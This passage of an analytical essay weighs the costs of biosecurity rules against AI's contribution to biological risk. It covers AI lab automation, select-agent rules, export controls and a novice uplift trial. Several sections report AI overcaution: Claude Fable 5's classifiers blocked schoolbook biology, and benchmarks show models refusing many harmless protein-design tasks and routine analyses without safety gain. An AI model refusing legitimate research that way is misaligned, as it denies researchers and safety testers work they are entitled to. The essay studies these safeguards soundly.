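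However, a design tool can save more time if its designs are also better, because they need less fine-tuning. A researcher quoted by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, estimates that with a perfect DNA sequence for a microbe that makes a biofuel, it would take a couple of weeks to synthesize the DNA and put it into a cell, and three to six months to grow the microbe at commercial scale. The same project now takes about ten years, and the researcher attributes the difference to repeated fine-tuning by people who can't predict what the cell will do.

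The number of rounds matters more than the time spent on design in each. If a project takes ten rounds of ten weeks each, and design takes two weeks of each round, a tool that cuts design time by 90 percent shortens the project from 100 weeks to 82. A tool that leaves design time unchanged but halves the number of rounds shortens it to 50.

A medicine also has to go through trials, which a biofuel doesn't, so perfect design would shorten its development by a smaller proportion. It could still save a lot of money by preventing failures. If better drugs raised the Phase 2 success rate in the table from 36 to 50 percent, companies would need between eight and nine programmes for each approval instead of about twelve. Laboratory and animal studies also matter more financially than their direct cost suggests. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that these studies account for 7 percent of direct spending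 on a successful drug, but 40 percent of the full cost once failures and the cost of capital are included.

Amodei hopes that better drugs will shorten trials too, and has speculated in an interview that a trial might take one year. There is some logic to this, since a trial needs fewer patients to detect a large effect than a small one. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier. The median enrolment period alone is now longer than a year, which supports her view.

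He also expects AI to replace some steps, for example by predicting toxicity so that companies test on fewer animal species, or by replacing part of a trial's comparison group with a synthetic one. The biologist published by Cremieux objects that drug companies already know about synthetic comparison groups, and that these are hard to construct and less convincing than randomly assigned ones. That seems right for now, but if regulators decided to accept such evidence, AI would affect much more of the ten years.

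If a rule took away the faster design tool entirely, the programme in the first example would lose about eleven months, which is the most it could lose from limits on the tool's capabilities. Delays caused by the rule itself have no such limit. If the team had to wait two years for a licence to use the tool, and had no other way to proceed, the programme would finish two years late however little time design normally takes. A critic who believes that slow experiments limit what AI can do should therefore worry more about rules that make researchers wait for permission than about rules that make a model somewhat less helpful.

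### What the experiments and trial data show

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had connected GPT-5 to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a cloud laboratory in Boston. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, a method that uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, and software rejected any that the robots couldn't make. The robots made the rest and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each produced. GPT-5 received the results and proposed the next batch.

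OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues at the two companies, accounts for 29,527 of them round by round. The work took six months. The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, which another group published in 2025.

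The saving is real, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from GPT-5. The cost per gram fell because each litre of mixture became about 23 percent cheaper and yielded 27 percent more protein. Most of the saving per litre came from using less bacterial extract and less DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients, and the laboratory's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both. The yield improved sharply in the fourth round, just after staff had changed the DNA and the way they prepared the extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the rival group's paper at that point. Neither human scientists nor conventional optimization software chose mixtures for the same robots, so there is nothing to compare GPT-5's results with.

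The laboratory was also only partly autonomous. Smith and colleagues report that Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions and prepared and loaded the ingredients. The team achieved the record price in small tubes that people filled by hand, and the same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein in the plates the robots used for most experiments. Another of the team's best mixtures produced clearly visible amounts of six of the twelve other proteins tested. OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the result for only one protein and one system, and that the work needed human oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

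The experiment still shows that a language model can run a long series of useful experiments with few errors, since only two of the 480 plates in the round-by-round count had fundamental design flaws. But each mixture generally had to incubate for 20 hours. The robots saved time by running thousands of reactions side by side, which suits a problem with many ingredients and a quick, cheap measurement. Testing whether a drug shrinks tumours in mice involves neither many ingredients nor a quick, cheap measurement.

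The best evidence from outside the AI companies concerns clinical trials. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared drug programmes at small companies that had verifiably used AI with programmes at similar companies that had not. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase 1, substantially more than in the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, so the AI programmes' advantage in Phase 1 was not offset by more failures in Phase 2. Too few programmes had completed Phase 3 to analyse.

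If 75 percent replaced the 60 percent in the table above and nothing else changed, companies would need to start trials on between six and seven drugs for each approval, instead of eight. That would be valuable, but the evidence for it is weak. The group of AI programmes was small, and projects were not randomly assigned to use AI. Most used it to design molecules, typically for targets that researchers already knew, and such projects may have been more likely to succeed even without AI. Roland also found no change in success rates across the industry, and development times grew longer.

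Results for the design tools are mixed. NTI cites work from early 2026 in which proteins designed with RFdiffusion bound to their targets about as tightly as antibodies used as medicines. It also cites a November 2025 test in which general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialized ones at predicting gene activity. The experts NTI interviewed said the models were being steadily refined during this period but were still limited by a shortage of good data.

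They expect a larger change within two to five years, when laboratories may be able to design molecules, test them and retrain the model in a continuous loop. If that happens, the complementarity argument will be much weaker for laboratory research, though it would still apply to trials.

### Who builds biological design tools

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, nearly all of them released since September 2024. Sentinel Bio funded the work. The researchers searched about 34,000 papers and used language models to pick out the relevant ones and extract the details, so the smaller figures are approximate. People did check every model that appeared to have safeguards.

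Universities produced the vast majority of the models. Companies are far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable, a group that includes the leading chatbots. Drug companies may also have undisclosed models. About 29 percent of the models with known developers came from collaborations between organizations in different countries.

Most of the models are small. Developers who reported their training computation used between 10^17 and 10^24 operations per model, and the largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth as much computation as those for the leading language models. Epoch AI thinks that a lack of good data limits progress more than a lack of computation does, and that computation may matter even less for abilities useful in an attack. That supports Halstead's doubts about computation thresholds.

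Developers share much of what they build. Some 58 percent of the models come with the code needed to run them, 46 percent with their training data and 23 percent with their weights. Fewer than 4 percent are available only through a controlled online connection. Epoch AI found safeguards in 95 percent of the frontier language models but in only 1.4 percent of the rest, which is fewer than twenty models. Many of the tools design ordinary drugs or enzymes and may need no safeguards, so the lack of them isn't necessarily negligence. But if a law required safeguards, almost every academic developer would have to do something new.

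Such a law would be harder for a small academic team to follow than for a large AI company, partly because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on the developer's size. Suppose that testing a model for dangerous abilities cost $100,000. That would be 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20 percent of the annual budget for a laboratory that runs on $500,000 in grants. The company probably also has lawyers and a security team already, while in the laboratory the doctoral student who wrote the code may have to learn the rules.

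The company can also control who uses its model, but a laboratory that publishes its model's weights cannot. The laboratory could leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, but Epoch AI warns that users can restore the missing ability with further training. To control access, the laboratory would have to keep a server running and vet its users, perhaps long after the grant has ended and the student has left.

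It would also be hard to decide who must comply. Developers made 253 of the 1,196 models by adapting an existing one, and 58 of those started from the ESM-2 family of protein models. A law covering every adapted model would apply to hundreds of small teams, while a law covering only the originals would apply to a handful of developers but allow someone to add a dangerous ability later without breaking any rule.

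These burdens depend heavily on how a government writes the law. The computation thresholds in California and the European Union, which even Evo 2 falls below, would exempt nearly all these teams. A rule based on dangerous data would cover only the university groups that work with that data.

### How much of biology involves dangerous pathogens

The number of researchers a narrow rule would affect depends on how many work with dangerous pathogens or data about them. As a rough indication, of the 1,009 models in the Epoch AI database whose training data is known, 38 (3.8 percent) used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences.

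That figure could be too low or too high. It misses models trained on other viruses or on bacteria. But Epoch AI searched specifically for models of pathogens and left out software that only interprets laboratory measurements, so pathogens probably make up a larger share of the database than of biology as a whole. The share of researchers may also differ from the share of models. A range of 1 to 5 percent of researchers seems reasonable, though it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. McCarty estimates that the United States has more than 500,000 life-science researchers, so this range would be roughly 5,000 to 25,000 people.

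Many of those people track new variants or update vaccines, and would have no use for the most sensitive data. A rule as narrow as the one Bloomfield and colleagues proposed would affect even fewer. But some of those researchers would be developing vaccines and treatments for the most dangerous diseases, so the harm could be out of proportion to the number of people affected.

A broader rule would affect many researchers outside this group. Gene therapists use modified viruses to deliver treatments, cancer researchers study viruses that cause tumours, and almost every molecular biologist puts DNA into bacteria. A safeguard triggered by the words "virus" or "toxin", rather than by specific dangerous work, could obstruct many of the 95 percent or more of researchers who never work with a potential pandemic pathogen.

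## What biosecurity restrictions have cost researchers

AI-specific rules have so far required almost nothing of biologists, so nobody can directly measure how much a strict rule would burden them. The closest evidence comes from AI companies' own safeguards and from older American rules on dangerous pathogens, research funding and exports.

### Four kinds of cost

Compliance work is the time and money people spend following a rule, for example by keeping records, training staff or securing a freezer. Delay is the time they spend waiting for permission. A false positive is a harmless request or order that a safeguard stops. Restrictions also lead scientists to abandon some research or decide not to begin it.

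Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, in *Opportunity Cost Analysis Framework*, explain how small direct and indirect costs can lead to larger downstream consequences. They built their framework from case studies of American rules on dangerous pathogens and dual-use research. Direct costs are money and time, including both "active" time spent on compliance work and "passive" time spent waiting for a review. Indirect costs follow from how people react, such as when projects slow down, students train in something else, or a university stops supporting the work. The downstream consequences fall on the whole country, which may end up with weaker defences against the attacks that the rule was meant to prevent.

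The direct costs of a rule can make a laboratory's research slower or smaller, and above a threshold that differs for each laboratory, people abandon the work. Suppose a rule takes 200 hours a year at each of 100 laboratories. If ten small laboratories have nobody to spare and give up, the country loses a tenth of its laboratories in that field. Adding up the hours gives only 20,000, roughly the working time of ten or twelve people, and leaves out this loss. Berger and colleagues therefore object to adding up direct costs across everyone affected, which is how governments usually assess a regulation.

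Compliance hours and waiting times are fairly easy to measure if someone keeps the records. Researchers can measure false positives by giving a model requests that experts consider harmless and counting the refusals, although experts disagree about which requests are harmless. Abandoned research leaves some evidence, such as authors who stop publishing on a pathogen. But the only way to estimate how much research nobody began is to compare a regulated field with a similar unregulated one, because there is no direct evidence of it.

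### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

The best-documented case of false positives involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with safety classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Each classifier is a separate AI system that looks for restricted requests. When it detects one, a less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The substitute was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later Opus 5.

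Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Anthropic blocked almost all of biology for Fable 5. It gave two reasons: well-resourced groups might seek help with high-risk research, and models had become better at practical scientific work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would also have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

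To make a classifier, Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, about which content to allow and which to block. It then trains the classifier on examples produced from those rules. Dual-use requests fall between the clearly harmless and the clearly harmful. The classifier is designed to block harmful and dual-use requests, along with a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. At launch, this margin included most of biology. Anthropic includes the margin because classifiers make mistakes and because someone planning an attack can phrase a dangerous request as ordinary research.

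Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that users send 100,000 biology requests a day, of which ten are dangerous. With a wide margin, the classifier might block all ten and 90,000 harmless ones, while with a narrow margin it might block nine and 5,000 harmless ones. Narrowing the margin would then let through 85,000 more harmless requests a day and one dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the one dangerous request could lead to. Better training can help the classifier block more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones at the same time.

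In early July, when Claude Fable 5 came back online after a US export-control order had taken it offline, NDTV Profit (2026) collected posts from users whose questions about mitochondria, or about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, had triggered the safeguards. A physician posted that Fable 5 would not give him the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped mid-task. These posts show that the classifier blocked schoolbook biology, but they are weak evidence of how often it did, because people post the most absurd cases.

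In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, test results and coursework should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It promises those users a trusted access option, with fewer restrictions for people it has verified.

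We can't learn much about researchers from either of Anthropic's two headline figures. At launch, the company said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covers all three subjects and all users, most of whom don't ask about biology. If 3 percent of sessions concerned biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, biology would add only three percentage points to the average, even though biologists would have lost the model completely.

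The 85 percent figure has a similar weakness. It measures the drop in fallbacks of every kind, with no starting number and no separate count of false positives. Many more people ask about blood tests than about protein design, so the figure could be accurate even if professional researchers noticed no change. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses.

With a fallback, however, the researcher still gets an answer from a strong model, so the loss is the difference between the two answers. Anthropic claims that its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. The company doesn't say how they would have done with Opus 4.8, so outside researchers probably lost less than a tenfold speedup. Because design is a small part of a drug programme, the delay to a finished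 medicine would be smaller still.

No law required the company to set this boundary, and the company moved it within two months, while customers were threatening to cancel their subscriptions. A boundary written into a statute would be harder to move. A law could also push companies towards wide margins indirectly, if it punished them for misuse but not for false positives. But no current or proposed rule described so far would require a company to block requests about caterpillars, and Fable 5's first two months are poor evidence of what regulation would do.

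### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Three groups outside the large AI companies measured refusals in 2026. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of task but have different targets, from a harmless human protein to a protein from a dangerous organism. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) asked 52 models 542 questions, including 144 that the researchers thought a model should answer no matter who asks.

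| Study | Requests that the authors treat as harmless or routine | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidener and colleagues | 47 design tasks on human proteins | 19 | 0 to 91.5% |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 analyses from published research | 16 combinations of model and software | 7 to 74% |
| Marshall and colleagues | 144 questions, some on sensitive subjects | 52 | Under 2% for most; 24% at worst |

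The results differ widely even for a single model. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent of the harmless design tasks in the first study but only 21 percent of the permitted questions in the third. Much of the gap probably arises because the permitted questions tend to be short and conceptual, whereas the design tasks involve planning real work. Among the design tasks, Anthropic's models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a human protein's structure and 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme.

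The results also depend on which requests count as legitimate. Marshall and colleagues classify detailed questions about engineering and measuring viruses as ones a model should answer only for verified scientists. A virologist without verified access would count each of those refusals as a false positive. Marshall's group works at SecureBio, which exists to reduce biological risks, while the other two studies were written mostly by people at companies that apply AI to biology. One of those people, Patrick Boyle, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that when he uses leading models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration". Each group's numbers lean in the direction one would expect from where its members work, so the false-positive rate for a typical biologist may lie between them.

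Refusing more requests doesn't always make a model safer. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33 percent of the harmless design tasks, and Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent. Both versions refused every task in the highest-risk group, so Weidener and colleagues could find no safety gain from the extra refusals. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused only 3 percent of the harmless tasks and 82 percent of the highest-risk ones. Refusing the highest-risk tasks can also hinder legitimate research, since someone developing an antidote might well need a protein that binds to a toxin.

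Marshall and colleagues found that models that refused more of the restricted questions also refused more of the permitted ones. But when they tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro again some weeks later, it refused 74 percent of the restricted questions, up from 46 percent, and its answers to the permitted ones had barely changed. Some of the loss to researchers seems to come from poorly engineered safeguards, which a company can fix without giving up protection.

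Nearly every combination Wintermute and colleagues tested refused routine work more often than work with a hidden hazard. They wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid suspicious words, while the routine tasks were full of terms like "pathogen", so any filter that reacts to words was bound to do badly. The result is therefore less damning than it sounds, but it does show that the filters react to words. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had examined the attached data. OpenAI's filter stopped 40 percent of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 percent, although it could not assess the tasks the filter had already stopped.

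False positives do more damage when an agent works through a task in many steps, because one refusal can end the whole run. A safeguard with a 2 percent chance of wrongly blocking each request would rarely affect someone asking single questions, but it would stop about a third of 20-step runs if the blocks were independent and any one of them ended the run.

None of the three studies reports results for Fable 5, and none measures hours lost. A researcher who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or try another model, and 13 of the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused 6 percent or less of the harmless tasks. The strictest was a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Switching limits how much any one company's caution hinders research, though the other model may be weaker. A law that bound every leading developer to the same standard would leave researchers with fewer alternatives.

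### What the select-agent rules cost

The evidence on compliance work and abandoned research is older and concerns laboratories. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* traces the federal list of controlled pathogens and toxins, known as *select agents*, to a 1996 law that regulated transfers of dangerous agents. After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which restricted who could access the agents, and then the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which tightened oversight further. Some agencies, including the Department of Defense, added their own programmes, which *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes as stricter than the federal baseline.

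The new laws also carried criminal penalties. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student in Connecticut who kept anthrax samples he should have destroyed and faced prison and large fines. Cases like his could push cautious people over Berger's threshold even where the paperwork alone would not.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for such effects by counting papers, authors and collaborations on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that isn't on the list.

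By most of the study's measures, the regulated fields grew. Scientists published more papers each year, new authors arrived faster, and more organizations worked together. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that doesn't require live, virulent bacteria. Author turnover also rose in the two regulated fields but not in the control, which may mean that some researchers gave up.

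The large effect was on output per dollar. The table's figures come from *Pathogen Security*, a later review of the rules, except for the last column, which is calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Control, not on the list | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

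CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*, an announcement from a university programme connected with the study, summarizes this as a two- to fivefold increase in cost. Elizabeth Casman, who led the work, blamed much of the increase on administration. According to Discover's *Study Patriot Act made anthrax research 5 6x more expensive*, the rules require laboratories to keep exhaustive records of how they transport, guard and use the agents.

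Accounts of the control conflict. *Discover* repeats a press report that the control's figures stayed the same, while *Pathogen Security* has them falling from 26 to 17. If the second account is right, research on an unregulated bacterium also became about 1.5 times as expensive, for reasons unrelated to the rules. Adjusting for that increase would leave research 3.7 times as expensive for anthrax and 1.5 times as expensive for Ebola.

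Even those numbers are probably too high as estimates of the rules' effect. Congress spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters. Much of that money probably went to secure buildings, animal facilities and vaccine development, which produce few papers, and new grants take years to produce any. When a field's budget grows quickly, the extra projects may also be less productive than existing ones. Anthrax and Ebola were under the same federal rules, but the cost rose far more for anthrax, the organism in the letters, which also suggests that the rules weren't the only cause. Part of that difference, though, could be because Ebola laboratories already worked under maximum containment and had less to change. *Pathogen Security* likewise concludes that regulation can't explain the whole increase.

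The rules seem to have made select-agent research noticeably more expensive, perhaps by half and perhaps by much more, while public money kept the field growing. That increase is a poor guide to what a rule on AI models would cost, because select-agent compliance is largely about physical things such as freezers, inventories and guards. A scheme that checked who may use a sensitive model would need identity checks and usage records instead. The more transferable lesson is that if a government attaches criminal penalties to honest record-keeping mistakes, it should expect some scientists to choose another subject.

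### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to transmit, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a case-by-case review. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said at the time that the pause had halted 21 projects and that his agency had since let ten go ahead as exceptions.

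Almost all of the time lost was what Berger calls passive time. The scientists could not restart the work by completing forms, and the remaining eleven projects may have waited as long as three years. This delay is the closest American parallel to the two-year licence delay in the earlier drug programme example.

Good evidence on the wider effects is hard to find. A count of halted projects leaves out proposals that researchers never wrote because they expected no funding. Comparing halted projects with exempted ones would also be weak evidence, because officials presumably exempted those with the clearest public-health value. The small numbers do show that a narrow rule can stop work completely for a few groups while leaving most biology research unrestricted.

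### Export rules that delay safety testing

Restrictions can also hinder people who test AI models for danger. In 2026 RAND tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate biological design tools. According to Stephen Turner's newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)*, the models whose weights are not public refused many of the tasks, especially those involving viral proteins, even though the test was a biosecurity assessment. RAND's results for those models therefore partly reflected their safeguards rather than their underlying ability.

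A developer testing its own model can switch off the safeguards, but it still has to obey export law. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes the problem. Doni Bloomfield led the 2024 proposal in *Science* for government evaluation of biological models, so the criticism comes from a supporter of testing.

Two sets of American rules apply. The Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses, including unpublished information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department controls military technology, including information about biological agents designed or modified for use as weapons. Under both, showing controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An American who shares a model's answers with a Canadian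 colleague in the same Manhattan office may therefore need a licence.

This matters because many leading biosecurity experts are not American, and testing a model for dangerous knowledge can produce the information that the rules control. Published information is exempt, but a company's confidential test results generally aren't. A first licence can take a month or more, while companies usually try to finish their evaluations within weeks. A company can delay its model until it has a licence, use only American testers and accept a weaker evaluation, or risk breaking the law.

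In Berger's framework, the month is passive time, and a company that drops its foreign experts has crossed the threshold. The public is then worse off because it gets a model that fewer qualified people have examined.

The burden depends on the expert's citizenship and on which department controls the information. Citizens of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, can receive much of the information under Commerce Department control without a licence. The State Department's exemptions for close allies exclude biological agents, so under its rules even a British or Canadian expert needs authorization. Both departments can issue authorizations that last several years, so a company that plans ahead may face the delay only once for each expert. Delays are therefore less of a problem for a large developer with a stable team than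 for one that brings in new specialists for each model.

Bloomfield and colleagues analyze the law but do not count delayed evaluations. The best sign that the problem is real is a complaint from OpenAI, which told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization. OpenAI has an interest in lighter regulation, but granting this request would make it easier for the company to look for dangers in its own products.

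There is also some doubt about whether testing is legal. Commerce Department rules forbid Americans anywhere in the world to provide services that they know may assist the development of biological weapons. An honest tester who gets a model to describe part of such a project shouldn't fall under that ban, but the department had not said so by December 2025, and some researchers may avoid testing rather than risk breaking the rules.

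The export rules also give developers a reason to test models before release, because a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gave controlled information to foreign users. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that incentive but remove the obstacle. They propose that both departments publish guidance on biosecurity evaluations, set deadlines for licence decisions, and create a narrow exception for approved organizations that screen their staff and keep records.

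These export rules apply to biological information, not AI models, but they would affect how burdensome an AI-specific rule would be. Companies can now avoid the licensing delay by testing less. If Congress required independent experts to evaluate each leading model before release, as Anthropic and others propose, without changing the export rules, waiting for licences could delay releases.

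## How much AI adds to the danger of a biological attack

Rules on AI models are worth their cost only if AI makes a biological attack noticeably more likely or more harmful. People who doubt that it does usually point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. The history of weapons programmes supports their argument, but recent experiments support it only partly.

### What written instructions leave out

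The Soviet Union developed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and assigned a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to produce it. The factory received detailed protocols and samples of the bacterium, but its staff needed five years to produce the weapon. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that they could not fill the gaps in the protocols until scientists from the Russian institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the factory's equipment, local conditions and the skills of its staff took another three years of experiments, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

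Some of the missing skill belongs to individuals, who may not realize that one of their habits is essential to an experiment. Teams also develop knowledge that no single member fully has and that tends to disappear when the team splits up. A third kind lies in how an organization divides work and lets people learn from each other. A chatbot might replace some individual skill by diagnosing a failed experiment. It would help much less with missing team or organizational knowledge, and groups that work in secret usually organize themselves in ways that make learning harder.

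The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* recounts that the cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop but harmed nobody, because the strain was harmless and several later steps went wrong. In 1995 the cult killed 13 people on Tokyo trains with sarin, a chemical weapon, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It had the money and the intent to kill, but it failed to produce an effective biological weapon.

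These cases are a poor guide to how long a small group would need today. Stepnogorsk had to manufacture on an industrial scale to military requirements. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an attacker needs a lot of it, whereas a contagious pathogen could in principle do great harm from a small release. A small group would not need a factory and might not need much of the organizational skill required to run one, but it would also have no visiting experts to fix its problems.

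### Skills that take weeks and skills that take years

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a paper from SecureBio, argues that the word "tacit" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes, in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to run a whole protocol in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. If that is right, the barrier is much lower than the Soviet example suggests, but outsiders can't easily check the claim, because a convincing public demonstration would itself help an attacker.

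They also point to the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a genetic engineering competition, each year. Most of those students have teachers, though, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says people gain tacit knowledge by working beside someone experienced. The teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home are better evidence for SecureBio's view.

In a 2025 paper summarized in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that people can break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities, and that a model can put much of the necessary guidance into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but used the internet to teach himself to make a bomb, solving unexpected problems along the way. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require.

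The example shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work alone. It applies imperfectly to biology because, as Olvera notes, a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours, whereas a trace of contamination rarely ruins a chemical reaction. Breivik also learned the work without a chatbot. If determined amateurs can already learn these skills from the internet, the existing risk is higher than sceptics think, but AI may add less to it than Brent and McKelvey think.

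Models seem to be getting better at the kind of adaptation that delayed Stepnogorsk. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could work out 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 earned 59 percent of the available marks, and the others earned between 34 and 47 percent. The researchers work for Benchling, which sells laboratory software. An experienced biologist could make good use of advice that is often right, but a novice may not be able to tell which parts are wrong.

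Robots could also replace some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe a system called BioMARS that grew cells about as well as people do. They also describe three experiments in which a robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. But today's automated laboratories can do only a narrow range of tasks, so they are of limited use to an amateur. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots would eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

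### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best test of the argument is a randomized trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and were trained only in safety and in using AI models.

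The five tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent).

That result rules out less than it appears to. The team had planned for about 40 percent of the model group and 19 percent of the internet group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

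Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent. The group with AI access was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

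Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people can pick up some tacit knowledge by watching a technique that they can't get from text. But 55 percent of the people with only the internet grew cells to the required standard. The researchers had expected most novices to fail at this, because biologists normally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor.

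*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, reanalyzes the DNA assembly task using participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, a task done on a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 56 had seemed to choose correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work. Twelve of those 29, or 41 percent, succeeded. Those who had used an unworkable combination or method had often received bad advice from a model.

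So about half of those who requested materials had no chance of success, however skilled they were in the lab. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan in 2025 were presumably more able than the rest. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect a new trial to find greater uplift, but they tested only the models' advice, not how people perform with it in a laboratory.

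### Why novices did better at a computer

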